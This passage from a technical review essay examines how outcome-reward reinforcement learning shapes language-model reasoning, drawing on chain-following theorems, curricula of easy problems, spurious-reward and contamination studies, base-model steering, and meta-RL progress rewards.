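In the task, the model sees the shuffled links of two separate chains, each with $n$ points, and a starting point on one of them. It must name the last point on that chain. With links 3→7, 8→2, 1→5, 6→4, 7→1 and 2→6, and starting point 3, the answer is 5. The model may write other points first, such as 7 and 1, and its attempt ends when it writes the last point of either chain. The reward is 1 if that point is correct and 0 otherwise, so guessing between the two ends succeeds half the time.

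A transformer computes each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a model that has to answer immediately gets the same number of rounds of computation however long the chain is. Ran-Milo and colleagues connect this limit to a conjecture in complexity theory. Transformers that answer in one step can compute only functions in TC⁰, the class of functions computable by circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size. Chain-following is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper as the input gets longer. Most researchers believe that some problems in NC¹ lie outside TC⁰, although nobody had proved it when the paper appeared. If so, then for any fixed depth there is a chain length at which a one-step transformer sometimes fails.

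This theorem rules out a perfect one-step model, but not one that is right almost every time. The proof needs only one case in which the right answer isn't the transformer's top choice, and the guaranteed loss of reward is $1/((2n)!\cdot 2(n-1))$, or about one part in $4\times10^{19}$ at $n=10$.

Writing down intermediate points removes the limit. Each point becomes part of the input for the next step, so the model only has to find the link that starts from the point it just wrote. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a single-layer transformer can do this with a success rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

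But a transformer can also reach the right end inefficiently. The paper constructs a second single-layer transformer that usually steps backwards along the chain and only occasionally forwards. It almost never crosses to the other chain, so it nearly always arrives at the right end eventually, but its attempts can be made arbitrarily long. An outcome reward does not distinguish this model from the efficient one, so the question is which of them training produces.

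For single-layer transformers of a simplified ("linear") kind, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that it produces the efficient one, under two main conditions. The first concerns the starting point. The untrained model must already be somewhat more likely to step forwards than backwards. It must also have a real chance of crossing between chains, so that it doesn't start out close to a solution. The second condition is that a fixed share of the training problems must be easy, with a starting point within a few steps of the end. Policy-gradient training then makes forward steps as reliable as one likes, in an amount of training that grows only with the square of the chain length, and it suppresses backward steps and crossings. (The theorem also requires a gap between the easy training problems and the hard ones, but experiments suggest that this is only an artefact of the proof.)

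The skill also transfers to problems longer than any in training. Training does more than select among complete solutions that the model already writes. If an untrained model steps forward 60% of the time, it will go straight along a chain of 100 links about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. If training raises the rate to 99.9%, it will do so in about 90% of attempts. Pass@k would not show this difference, because even a model that wanders at random reaches the right answer about half the time.

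### Why easy problems matter

Training barely changes the model's behaviour if the training set has no easy problems, meaning that every problem starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end. A substantial change would then require training for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a model steps forward 90% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random place, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. With three steps to go, it makes no jumps in 73% of attempts and answers correctly in about 86%. Cutting the rate of jumps from 10% to 9% raises accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, which training can detect. With 100 steps to go, the model almost always jumps at least once and answers correctly about 50% of the time. The same reduction in jumps raises accuracy by less than 0.003 percentage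 points.

On long chains, about half the answers are right, so the advantages are not zero, but they are almost unrelated to how well the model followed the chain. Training therefore has nothing consistent to reinforce. This failure differs from the one in GRPO where every answer in a group is wrong and the model gets no signal.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, examined what happens between the two extremes, when training mixes problems of many lengths. Their model has to apply a series of transformations in the right order. They give it the ability to carry out a single transformation and study only how reinforcement learning teaches it to combine transformations. Beyond a critical length, the signal at the start of training is exponentially weak, as it is for long chains. With a mixture of lengths, though, the model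 masters the short problems first, which makes slightly longer ones learnable, and so on, without anyone having to put the problems in order. Progress is steady if the lengths increase smoothly, but large gaps between them make it stall for a long time and then jump. Huang and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained language models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

They suggest that such jumps may explain the "aha moments" reported in models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If so, a sudden improvement may only mean that the model took a long time to cross a gap in difficulty between its training problems, not that it had a sudden insight.

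Easy problems may also compensate for a poor starting point. Ran-Milo and colleagues dropped most of the simplifying assumptions and trained single-layer transformers from tiny random weights, which give the model almost no initial preference between forward and backward steps. The training problems included every possible starting point. The models still solved 100% of problems with chains of 4 or 8 points and 99.3% with chains of 12, nearly always by going straight along the chain. The team also trained a model on chains of 12 points using only problems that needed at most four steps. It then solved every test problem, including those that needed 11 steps.

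The theorem's starting requirement is not always necessary in practice, at least on chains this short. When the starting point is next to the end, even a random choice is sometimes right, and training can build on those correct choices. On competition mathematics, random choices won't be enough for a language model, so the easy problems must be ones it can already sometimes reason through.

### Experiments with language models

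Ran-Milo and colleagues then tested the role of easy problems on two 3-billion-parameter language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each problem is a shuffled list of equations relating 15 variables, each 0 or 1, and the model must find the value of one of them, the target. Each variable depends on at most two others, and a problem's difficulty is the length of the longest path of dependencies leading to the target. The team trained the models with GRPO for 800 training steps, rewarding only the correct answer and the format, and tested them on the hardest problems, whose longest path has 14 steps.

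| Path lengths in training | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models trained only on the hardest problems scored about 50%, which is chance because every answer is 0 or 1. Those trained on shorter problems did very well, even when they never saw the hardest kind in training. Variety alone doesn't explain the difference. The Qwen model scored 96.8% when trained on three levels of difficulty ranging from fairly easy to hardest, but 52.9% when trained on the three hardest levels.

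A further experiment used a small model with 100 million parameters, pretrained on worked solutions to arithmetic problems with up to ten operations. After reinforcement learning on only 20-operation problems, it solved 43% of such problems at least once in 128 attempts. When trained instead on problems with 10 to 20 operations, it solved 85% of them. The "easy" problems here were simply those at the edge of what the model had seen in pretraining. Ran-Milo and colleagues adapted the set-up from *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which similarly found reinforcement learning most useful on problems that are challenging but within reach. That paper also found that a little prior exposure to a new setting helps a model apply its reasoning there.

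These experiments are good evidence that the mix of problems can determine whether outcome rewards work, but weaker evidence about where reasoning comes from. The two 3-billion-parameter models had already been through instruction tuning, so this wasn't zero RL. They were also prompted to reason, and each response began with a sentence about thinking through the equations. The models could already write out steps, and training made them good at a particular kind of problem.

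### A temporary aid or a permanent need

In Hanna and Corrado's theory a perfect policy never thinks, but in Ran-Milo and colleagues' theory a transformer has to write intermediate steps to be perfect. Both results can be true because they make different assumptions about how much an agent can do in a single step. Hanna and Corrado's ideal policy can store the best action for every state, as in an enormous lookup table, so once training has filled in the table, thinking only causes delay. A transformer of fixed depth can't hold such a table for chains of every length. It has to compute the answer, and some problems take more computation than its layers can do in a single step.

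The right description depends partly on the task. Ran-Milo and colleagues' proof relies on fixed-depth circuits being able to add a long list of numbers, so it does not rule out that a language model could learn Hanna and Corrado's addition problems well enough to drop the intermediate sums. But for chain-following, and perhaps for much of mathematics, more training would not remove the need for written steps.

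Hanna and Corrado's proof that optimal policies don't think also requires a discount that makes each extra step lower the return. Standard reinforcement learning for language models typically has no such discount, so a policy could keep even useless thoughts and still be optimal, provided that it finished within the length limit. So we shouldn't expect reasoning models to stop producing long traces under an outcome reward alone.

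### How much of this is meta-reasoning

Ran-Milo and colleagues mostly explain reasoning rather than meta-reasoning. A model that follows a chain one link at a time is doing object-level work. It doesn't assess its progress, and its only cue to stop is reaching the end of a chain. Training even removes backward steps, the closest thing in the task to reviewing earlier work, because they never help there.

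The language models' solutions contain a little more control. In one example, the Llama model needs the value of a variable, so it traces what that variable depends on back through four others to a known value, then works forward to fill them in. Ran-Milo and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.1, to check 100 correct solutions to a simpler version of the task, and it classified 98 as following this plan. Choosing what to work out next is a form of control, but the model can follow the same routine on every problem without judging whether its approach is working.

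Hanna and Corrado's theory is closer to meta-reasoning because it concerns the choice between thinking and acting. Their agent learns to think where thinking is worth the delay and to stop where it isn't. But the training procedure weighs the benefit of thinking against the delay, and the agent only learns the resulting behavior. In the grid, for example, the agent outputs B when it reaches the first corner, which requires identifying its location but not detecting errors in its reasoning.

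Backtracking from a failed approach is a more demanding case. Wei and Kim (2026) prove in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning can teach a simple version of it. Their model moves around a map that it learned in pretraining. From a fork, $W$ branches lead to different endpoints, only one of which is the target. Each branch contains $K$ sections where the path splits into $L$ parallel tracks that later rejoin. A model that reaches a wrong endpoint must return to the fork. On the way back, at the end of each section nearest the fork, one path leads towards the fork and $L$ lead back towards the dead end, so a model that chooses at random usually goes the wrong way.

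Wei and Kim show that fine-tuning on the shortest correct paths doesn't help with this, because those paths never include a retreat. The expected time to reach the target stays proportional to $WL^K$. Reinforcement learning also trains the model on its own wrong turns, which teaches it to keep retreating once it has started and reduces the expected time to the order of $WK$. With three branches ($W$), five tracks ($L$) and ten sections ($K$), and ignoring constant factors, the time falls from about 29 million steps to 30 steps. A base model can also learn this skill by fine-tuning on the trained model's traces.

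In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, the base model already takes every backward step some of the time, but not consistently enough to get back to the fork. Training therefore makes backtracking frequent rather than creating it, although the paper's plain-language summary describes the necessary ability as "not natively present in the base model". The reward subtracts a penalty for each step, which takes it outside standard reinforcement learning as defined here. Wei and Kim expect a fixed limit on length to have the same effect, but they don't prove it.

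The two-chain task and the forked map suggest that reinforcement learning keeps or removes backtracking according to whether it helps on the training problems. A model trained on problems it can solve without backtracking may therefore learn to reason without learning to reconsider. Even on the forked map, the model does not have to learn monitoring. A wrong endpoint has only one way out, so the model never has to decide whether its approach has failed. In mathematics, a failed approach often looks much like one that needs more algebra, and these theorems do not cover how a model would learn to tell the two apart.

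## The view that training selects what the base model already does

The theorems about chains and maps assume a model that already takes the useful steps some of the time. Many researchers think language models start out much the same way, and that reinforcement learning only makes good answers more frequent, without adding new reasoning ability. The best-known evidence comes from Yue and colleagues, who found in 2025 that base models catch up with trained ones when both get enough attempts at each problem. Part of the case also follows from what the training maximises.

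### What maximising reward does to a base model

Many versions of reinforcement learning for language models subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a single question, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of writing answer $y$, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Training then looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

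The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ has moved from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. To find the maximum, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Rearranging this gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting it into the objective leaves

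$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The remaining sum is the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a success rate of $p$ becomes

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}$$

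A base model that succeeds 5% of the time would succeed 28% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 89% of the time at $\beta=0.2$. A success rate of zero stays at zero for any $\beta$.

The formula also limits how much checking the training can produce. Every right answer gets the same multiplier, so training doesn't change their relative proportions. Suppose 40% of the base model's right answers to a question contain a check, but only 8% of its wrong ones do. With a 5% success rate, about 10% of its answers contain a check before training. At $\beta=0.2$ this rises to 36%, and no value of $\beta$ could take it above 40%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) accordingly describes training with this penalty as redistributing probability within the pretrained model.

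Some recipes drop the penalty but still multiply the old probabilities. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an idealised training step that multiplies each token's old probability by an exponential of its advantage, then rescales the results to add up to one. Under this step, a token that starts with a probability of zero would still never appear.

However, a language model gives every possible string a nonzero probability, so no success rate is exactly zero. At $\beta=0.05$, the formula would raise a success rate of one in a million to 99.8%. But the formula describes where training would end up if it could take every answer into account. Real training learns only from the answers the model samples, so its result depends on which solutions sampling finds, and sampling would almost never find a one-in-a-million solution.

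Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular line from a film. One model, which already produced the line about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 training steps and then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned. Reinforcement learning succeeded quickly when the researchers first fine-tuned a model to produce the line often, and failed when they fine-tuned it to produce the line almost never. They also report that a reward that gives partial credit for close attempts can teach a model behaviour it would almost never have sampled. The barrier therefore comes from all-or-nothing rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

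The formula also leaves out what a network carries over from easy questions to hard ones, so a base model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much training can improve it. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the model OLMo-2. Both scored 3.5% on the same arithmetic problems. After identical training with correct rewards, the best run from one checkpoint reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

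### Training with meaningless rewards

If training mainly brings out what a model can already do, even a poor reward might be enough to improve it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that specialises in mathematics, with several replacements for the correct reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

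| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues trace much of this to a behavior they call code reasoning. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and then predicted the code's output, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were correct 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin its answer with a statement that it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

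The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, wrote code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and nearly all of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code. Llama and OLMo-2 models had no useful way of using code for training to reinforce. Random and wrong rewards mostly left their accuracy about the same or lowered it, and OLMo-2 improved substantially only with correct rewards.

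Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Without clipping, random rewards are as likely to lower the probability of a right answer as to raise it, because GRPO's advantages average zero. In a typical set-up, clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability further once it has risen by a fifth. A token at 10% reaches that limit at 12%, but a token at 85% can never reach it, because the limit would be 102%. Random rewards therefore tend to reinforce what the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, the steady gain disappeared, and different runs improved or got worse by chance.

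### Challenges and replies

Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. When they trained the same model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution was at most about a seventeenth of the ordinary training signal. Their runs often improved with clipping turned off.

They propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. In a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are right, they find that the right answers lose a total of $n_c(G-n_c)/G$ in advantage under random rewards. With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are right and 1.75 if 14 are. But this loss equals the total advantage that correct rewards would have given the right answers, so on average random rewards remove the whole signal, in strong models as well as weak ones. The calculation may explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but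 it doesn't explain why they improve.

A more damaging possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It reproduced none from a set of problems released after the model. Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards, which gave partial credit for close answers, produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

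The starting scores may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results, and argue that the papers understated what the models could do before training. Shao's team reported in a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that adding irrelevant text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as the 21-point gain from training it with random rewards. Much of the gain from training therefore probably comes from getting the model to answer in a way that suits it. In the 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect better reasoning.

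Contamination doesn't explain every case. Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in a Llama model fine-tuned on R1's traces, although they acknowledge that its base and teacher models also show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Mao and colleagues have cleaner evidence because they used synthetic arithmetic problems. Early in OLMo-2's pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised its accuracy by about 80 points on average, from 2.5%, but random rewards raised it by only 4 points. Shortly after mid-training began, random rewards raised it by 27 points on average, from 13.5%.

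That average depended heavily on luck, as four of the eight runs reached 59% or more and accounted for most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 12 points to that gain of 27, and the gain exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can help when the training questions are a narrow set of mathematics questions that the model already tends to answer correctly, but make the model worse when the training questions are broad.

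*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, treats the cause of these gains as an open question. Whatever the cause, a random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from what the model could already do. This is good evidence that selection can produce large gains in some models, but much weaker evidence about correct rewards, which work in more model families and appear to have a different effect even in Qwen. When Shao and colleagues used correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first but then fell as the model became better at solving problems in ordinary language. None of these experiments isolates checking or backtracking, so they are only indirect evidence about meta-reasoning.

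### Steering a base model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) took the more direct approach of trying to make base models reason like trained ones without changing the base models' parameters.

The researchers first collected traces from a trained model and recorded its average internal activity during each sentence. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pattern of activity as a combination of a few recurring ones. They limited it to 5 to 15 recurring patterns, so that each would correspond to a broad kind of reasoning step, and had a language model name the patterns from example sentences. The categories therefore came from the model's activity instead of a list the researchers had drawn up in advance.

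For each category, Venhoff and colleagues looked for a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the base model's activity to induce that kind of step. They ran the base model on the trained model's traces, found the places where the two models predicted different tokens, and adjusted the vectors so that the base model's predictions at those places came closer to the trained model's.

The resulting hybrid runs both models and writes the next token when they agree on it. When they disagree, the trained model's activity determines the category of step, the researchers add the matching vector to the base model, and the base model writes the token. The trained model therefore controls when a vector is added and which one, but every token is one the base model predicts, with or without a vector.

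For four models trained from Qwen2.5 base models by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models on three sets of math problems. In the largest pair, with 32 billion parameters, the base model scored 61% on MATH-500, the hybrid 82% and the trained model 96%. Steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens. For models fine-tuned on traces, the hybrid closed only about 11% of the gap.

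The timing of the steering and the choice of category both mattered. In tests with the 1.5-billion and 32-billion-parameter pairs, the full method closed about 77% of the gap on two of the problem sets. Steering towards random categories closed only 20–28%. Steering at random positions closed 28% for the larger model and made the smaller one perform worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already do, while fine-tuning on traces also changes the steps themselves.

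The 76% figure somewhat overstates the support for this conclusion. The hybrid closed only about half of the gap on the two harder problem sets for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 49–60% for the 32-billion-parameter one, so it still lacks much of what the larger models learned. The vectors also come from training on the trained model's choice of words, so they may carry some of its knowledge into the base model. And the base scores look suspiciously low. On GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter one. A larger model is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic, so part of the gap probably comes from how base models respond to the prompt.

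Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, show how misleading such gaps can be. They trained a small instruction-tuned model whose answers counted only if they were correct and in the required format. Its score rose from 5% to 17.5%, mostly because it used the format more often. Steering the original model towards the features that training had strengthened, such as line breaks and symbols around formulas, raised its score to 19.2%. Its accuracy regardless of format changed much less. But that accuracy rose from 30% to 41% over another 2,000 training steps, so training could improve more than formatting. Venhoff and colleagues avoided the simplest version of the formatting problem by using a language model to grade answers.

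A simpler intervention supports their point about timing. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer 120 AIME problems, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's. They replaced only about 4% of tokens, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. But each replacement affects all the text after it, and the answers became almost twice as long, so replacing few tokens doesn't mean the reasoning changed little.

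### When learning "when" is meta-reasoning

If Venhoff and colleagues are right, training leaves a model's reasoning steps unchanged but teaches it when to use each one. That would make it training in control, which is half of meta-reasoning and includes starting a check, dropping a method and stopping.

The selection view may then be compatible with some learned meta-reasoning, even though it seems to rule it out. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to manage the ways it already has of solving equations without adding new ones. Similarly, a student who already knows how to check an integral learns something about reasoning when they start doing it at the right moments, even if they learn no new calculus.

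If training takes a model from timing its checks well in a few answers to doing so in most, the model has acquired a disposition of the kind that Stanovich assigns to the "reflective mind". A defender of the selection view could reply that the base model's best answers already contain well-timed checks, and that training only made those answers more common. That would explain where the good timing came from, but the trained model would still have it.

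A better reply is that good timing can be a habit, without any monitoring. A timer that turns on the heating at six every morning doesn't measure the temperature, as a thermostat does, but it may still come on mostly when the house is cold. Similarly, a model could learn to check its work after every long calculation because errors are common there, without detecting any sign that a particular one has gone wrong.

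Some of what training adds is clearly a habit. With replacements from the trained model, all 1,920 answers that Zhang and colleagues collected began with "Alright". An opening that never varies can't reflect how the reasoning is going, yet making the base model start with "Alright" closed 35% of the gap by itself. The later replacements added another 5.2 percentage points. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce this benefit, so the useful choices seem to depend on what the model has written so far. But a habit can also depend on the text, as checking after long calculations does. These interventions measure how much the timing helps, but not whether it responds to signs of error.

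The difference could greatly affect accuracy. Suppose that 20% of a model's calculations are wrong, that it has room to recheck 30% of them, and that a recheck always fixes an error. If it picks calculations regardless of whether they are wrong, its accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. If it uses its uncertainty to choose and rechecks nine-tenths of the wrong ones, its accuracy rises to 98%. An outcome reward would favour either policy over never checking, but it could strengthen the second policy only if the model's uncertainty already had some influence on where it checks.

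## The view that rewarding only the final answer is not enough

Some researchers doubt that rewarding correct answers will reliably teach a model to monitor and control its reasoning. They want to change what the model imitates before reinforcement learning, how long it may think, or what the reward measures. Several still use an outcome reward, so they often disagree with its supporters more about the rest of the training than about the reward.

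### Writing out the search

Xiang and colleagues start from the complaint that published solutions leave out the search behind them. They describe how a person really produces a solution as

$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where $q$ is the question, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the written steps, $a$ is the answer, and $z_1$ to $z_K$ are the thoughts the writer left out. They call these missing thoughts a Meta Chain-of-Thought. In school algebra little is missing, because following the textbook's steps in order is how one finds the answer. But the proof for the windmill problem opens by choosing a line that splits the points roughly in half, and the reason only becomes clear later. A solver has to know the whole approach before writing the first line.

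A model trained on such proofs must predict that first line from the question alone. Xiang and colleagues argue that this can be arbitrarily hard, just as giving an answer without any working can be. Writing out the search should make the steps easier to predict, as writing out the steps does for the answer.

Xiang and colleagues propose training in two stages. In the first, a search algorithm explores many possible steps for each problem, and the developers write out the search as one continuous text, including the dead ends and the returns to earlier points. The model learns to imitate these "linearised" search traces. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards correct final answers. Xiang and colleagues consider the first stage critical because ordinary models rarely reconsider. With standard prompts, the models they tested acknowledged an error or doubt in fewer than 0.5% of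 solutions. Prompting the models to check their work raised this to as much as 26%, but did not consistently improve accuracy.

They also suggest multiplying the reward by $\gamma^{|Z|}$, where $|Z|$ is the length of the search and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma=0.9999$, a right answer would receive a reward of 0.90 after 1,000 tokens of search and 0.37 after 10,000. This adds the penalty for delay that Hanna and Corrado's theory assumes and a plain outcome reward lacks.

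Xiang and colleagues conclude that "meta-RL does not arise from standard RL". Part of their evidence comes from programming problems, where a model trained to make a single attempt did worse than its base model when both were given many attempts. A model trained with up to three successive attempts kept improving well beyond three. However, they concede that a language model can make several attempts within one long answer, so an outcome reward could in theory teach it to explore. They also argued that most models had been through reinforcement learning without learning to reason this way, and that the training of the exceptions, including R1, was undisclosed. DeepSeek published R1-Zero's training method soon afterwards, which greatly weakens that argument.

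### Learning how to spend a token budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to do well at a task, while meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains it to use its early attempts at a new task to improve later ones. Setlur and Kumar, at Carnegie Mellon University, apply this idea to reasoning models in a blog post, treating each problem as a new task and each stretch of the trace as an attempt, or "episode". The model should learn a general procedure for using its token budget, including when to pursue an approach, check it or switch to another.

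Setlur and Kumar think the selection view is largely right about training with narrow problem sets, an outcome reward and a limit below about 8,000 tokens. Under those conditions, a model can most easily increase its reward by repeating solutions that already work. They expect new strategies to appear when training favours longer chains of attempts, checks and revisions than the base model would normally write.

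Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, a paper to which Setlur and Kumar contributed, turn this into a measurable goal. They divide a trace into episodes at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". After each episode, they can stop the model and make it give its best answer. Write $J_j$ for the chance that this answer is right at point $j$, and $J^*_j$ for the best chance that any model fine-tuned from the same base could have with the same number of episodes. The cumulative regret over $k$ episodes is then

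$$\Delta_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\big(J^*_j-J_j\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the best possible chance of reaching the right answer is 0.9 throughout. If a model's chances after each of three episodes are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, its regret is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0, or 0.8. If they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, its regret is 1.4. An outcome reward would be the same for both traces if both ended in the right answer.

Nobody knows $J^*_j$, so Qu and colleagues reward progress instead. The bonus for an episode is the chance of a right answer after it minus the chance before it. If the first trace started with a 0.2 chance, its three episodes would earn bonuses of 0.3, 0 and 0.4. A failed attempt can also earn a bonus if it helps the model find the answer later. The bonus is close to the benefit term in the value of computation, but it subtracts nothing for the tokens used.

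A trace's bonuses add up to the final chance of a correct answer minus the initial one, so the total alone isn't enough to tell which episodes helped. In the reinforcement learning version, the researchers therefore stop a trace after a random number of episodes and sample answers both immediately and after more thought. They compare the rewards to see whether it was worth continuing from that point.

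In tests on two models with 1.5 billion parameters, the progress reward beat GRPO by 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points on average across five mathematics benchmarks. GRPO had added only 0.5 and 1.1 points to the starting models' scores, so the progress reward's total gain was small, even though Qu and colleagues describe it as two to three times GRPO's. Both models had already been trained on reasoning traces or by reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement. The progress reward had a clearer advantage in token efficiency, which was about 1.5 times that of GRPO.

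Their evidence that existing training falls short is less direct. In long traces from a 32-billion-parameter model, extra episodes often failed to improve the answer. But that model had learned by imitating R1's traces, so this may result from imitation rather than from training with an outcome reward.

### When checking pays

A simple calculation shows when an outcome reward should favour long chains of attempts and checks. Suppose a model's attempts succeed 20% of the time. It checks each attempt, accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and tries again until it accepts. On each attempt, it has a $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ chance of accepting a right answer and a $0.8\times0.1=0.08$ chance of accepting a wrong one. Its final accuracy is therefore

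$$\frac{0.18}{0.18+0.08}=69\%$$

and it needs about four attempts on average. If it also accepted 90% of wrong answers, its accuracy would be $0.18/(0.18+0.72)$, or 20%, the same as without any checking. More generally, retrying helps only if the model accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. An outcome reward therefore favours long chains only where checking is better than guessing.

This loop is a small case of meta-reasoning, because the model's judgment of its work determines whether it continues. The judgment doesn't need a separate reward, but the model does need enough room to try again after rejecting an attempt. If it could make only one attempt, and earned nothing when it rejected that attempt, checking would lower its accuracy from 20% to 18%. With room for three attempts its accuracy would be 41%, and with ten it would be 66%. A tight length limit could therefore train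 a model to stop checking even if its checks were good.

Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, found both effects in language models. They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, rewarding correct answers in both. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, and the model was much better at checking an equation than at finding one. The other task was multiplying large numbers, and the model was poor at checking its answers.

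On Countdown, the model learned to write longer answers and kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. On multiplication, its answers didn't lengthen steadily, and 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on correct multiplication traces that included checks of intermediate steps. After that, reinforcement learning on multiplication also produced longer answers and further improvement. The fine-tuning may also have made the model better at multiplication itself, but the result fits the calculation well, since the same reward had very different effects depending on whether the model could check its work.

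Setlur and colleagues trace much of the lengthening to the penalty on wrong answers, which also makes the model less likely to produce the token that ends each one. Some of the lost probability can shift to continuing the response, for example with "Wait" and another check. When they removed this penalty and trained only on right answers, the number of attempts stopped growing. The penalty encourages the model to continue after any wrong answer, whether or not it has noticed a mistake. The extra checks then earn a reward only if they help it find the right answer.

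The length limit also mattered. On easy competition problems, a limit of 4,000 tokens taught the model to stop too early, while 16,000 made training difficult. A limit of 8,000 gave the best results when the model could later use more tokens. But adding hard problems at 8,000 tokens shortened the traces again. The e3 recipe therefore starts with easy problems and an 8,000-token limit, then moves to harder problems with 16,000. Its rule of thumb is to use the smallest limit at which doubling the budget would multiply accuracy by no more than 1.2.

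Training with e3 raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME, and from 22.2% to 24.7% on the 2025 HMMT, another mathematics competition. The model also kept improving when allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer, twice its training limit. These figures compare the trained model with its starting point, so they don't show how much the curriculum added to ordinary outcome-reward training. But on Countdown, changing difficulty and length together worked better than changing only the length or using no curriculum. Because e3 still rewards only the final answer, its success is evidence that such a reward can be enough with suitable problems and length limits.

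### Training monitoring and control separately

Other methods give meta-reasoning its own training signal or its own part of the system.

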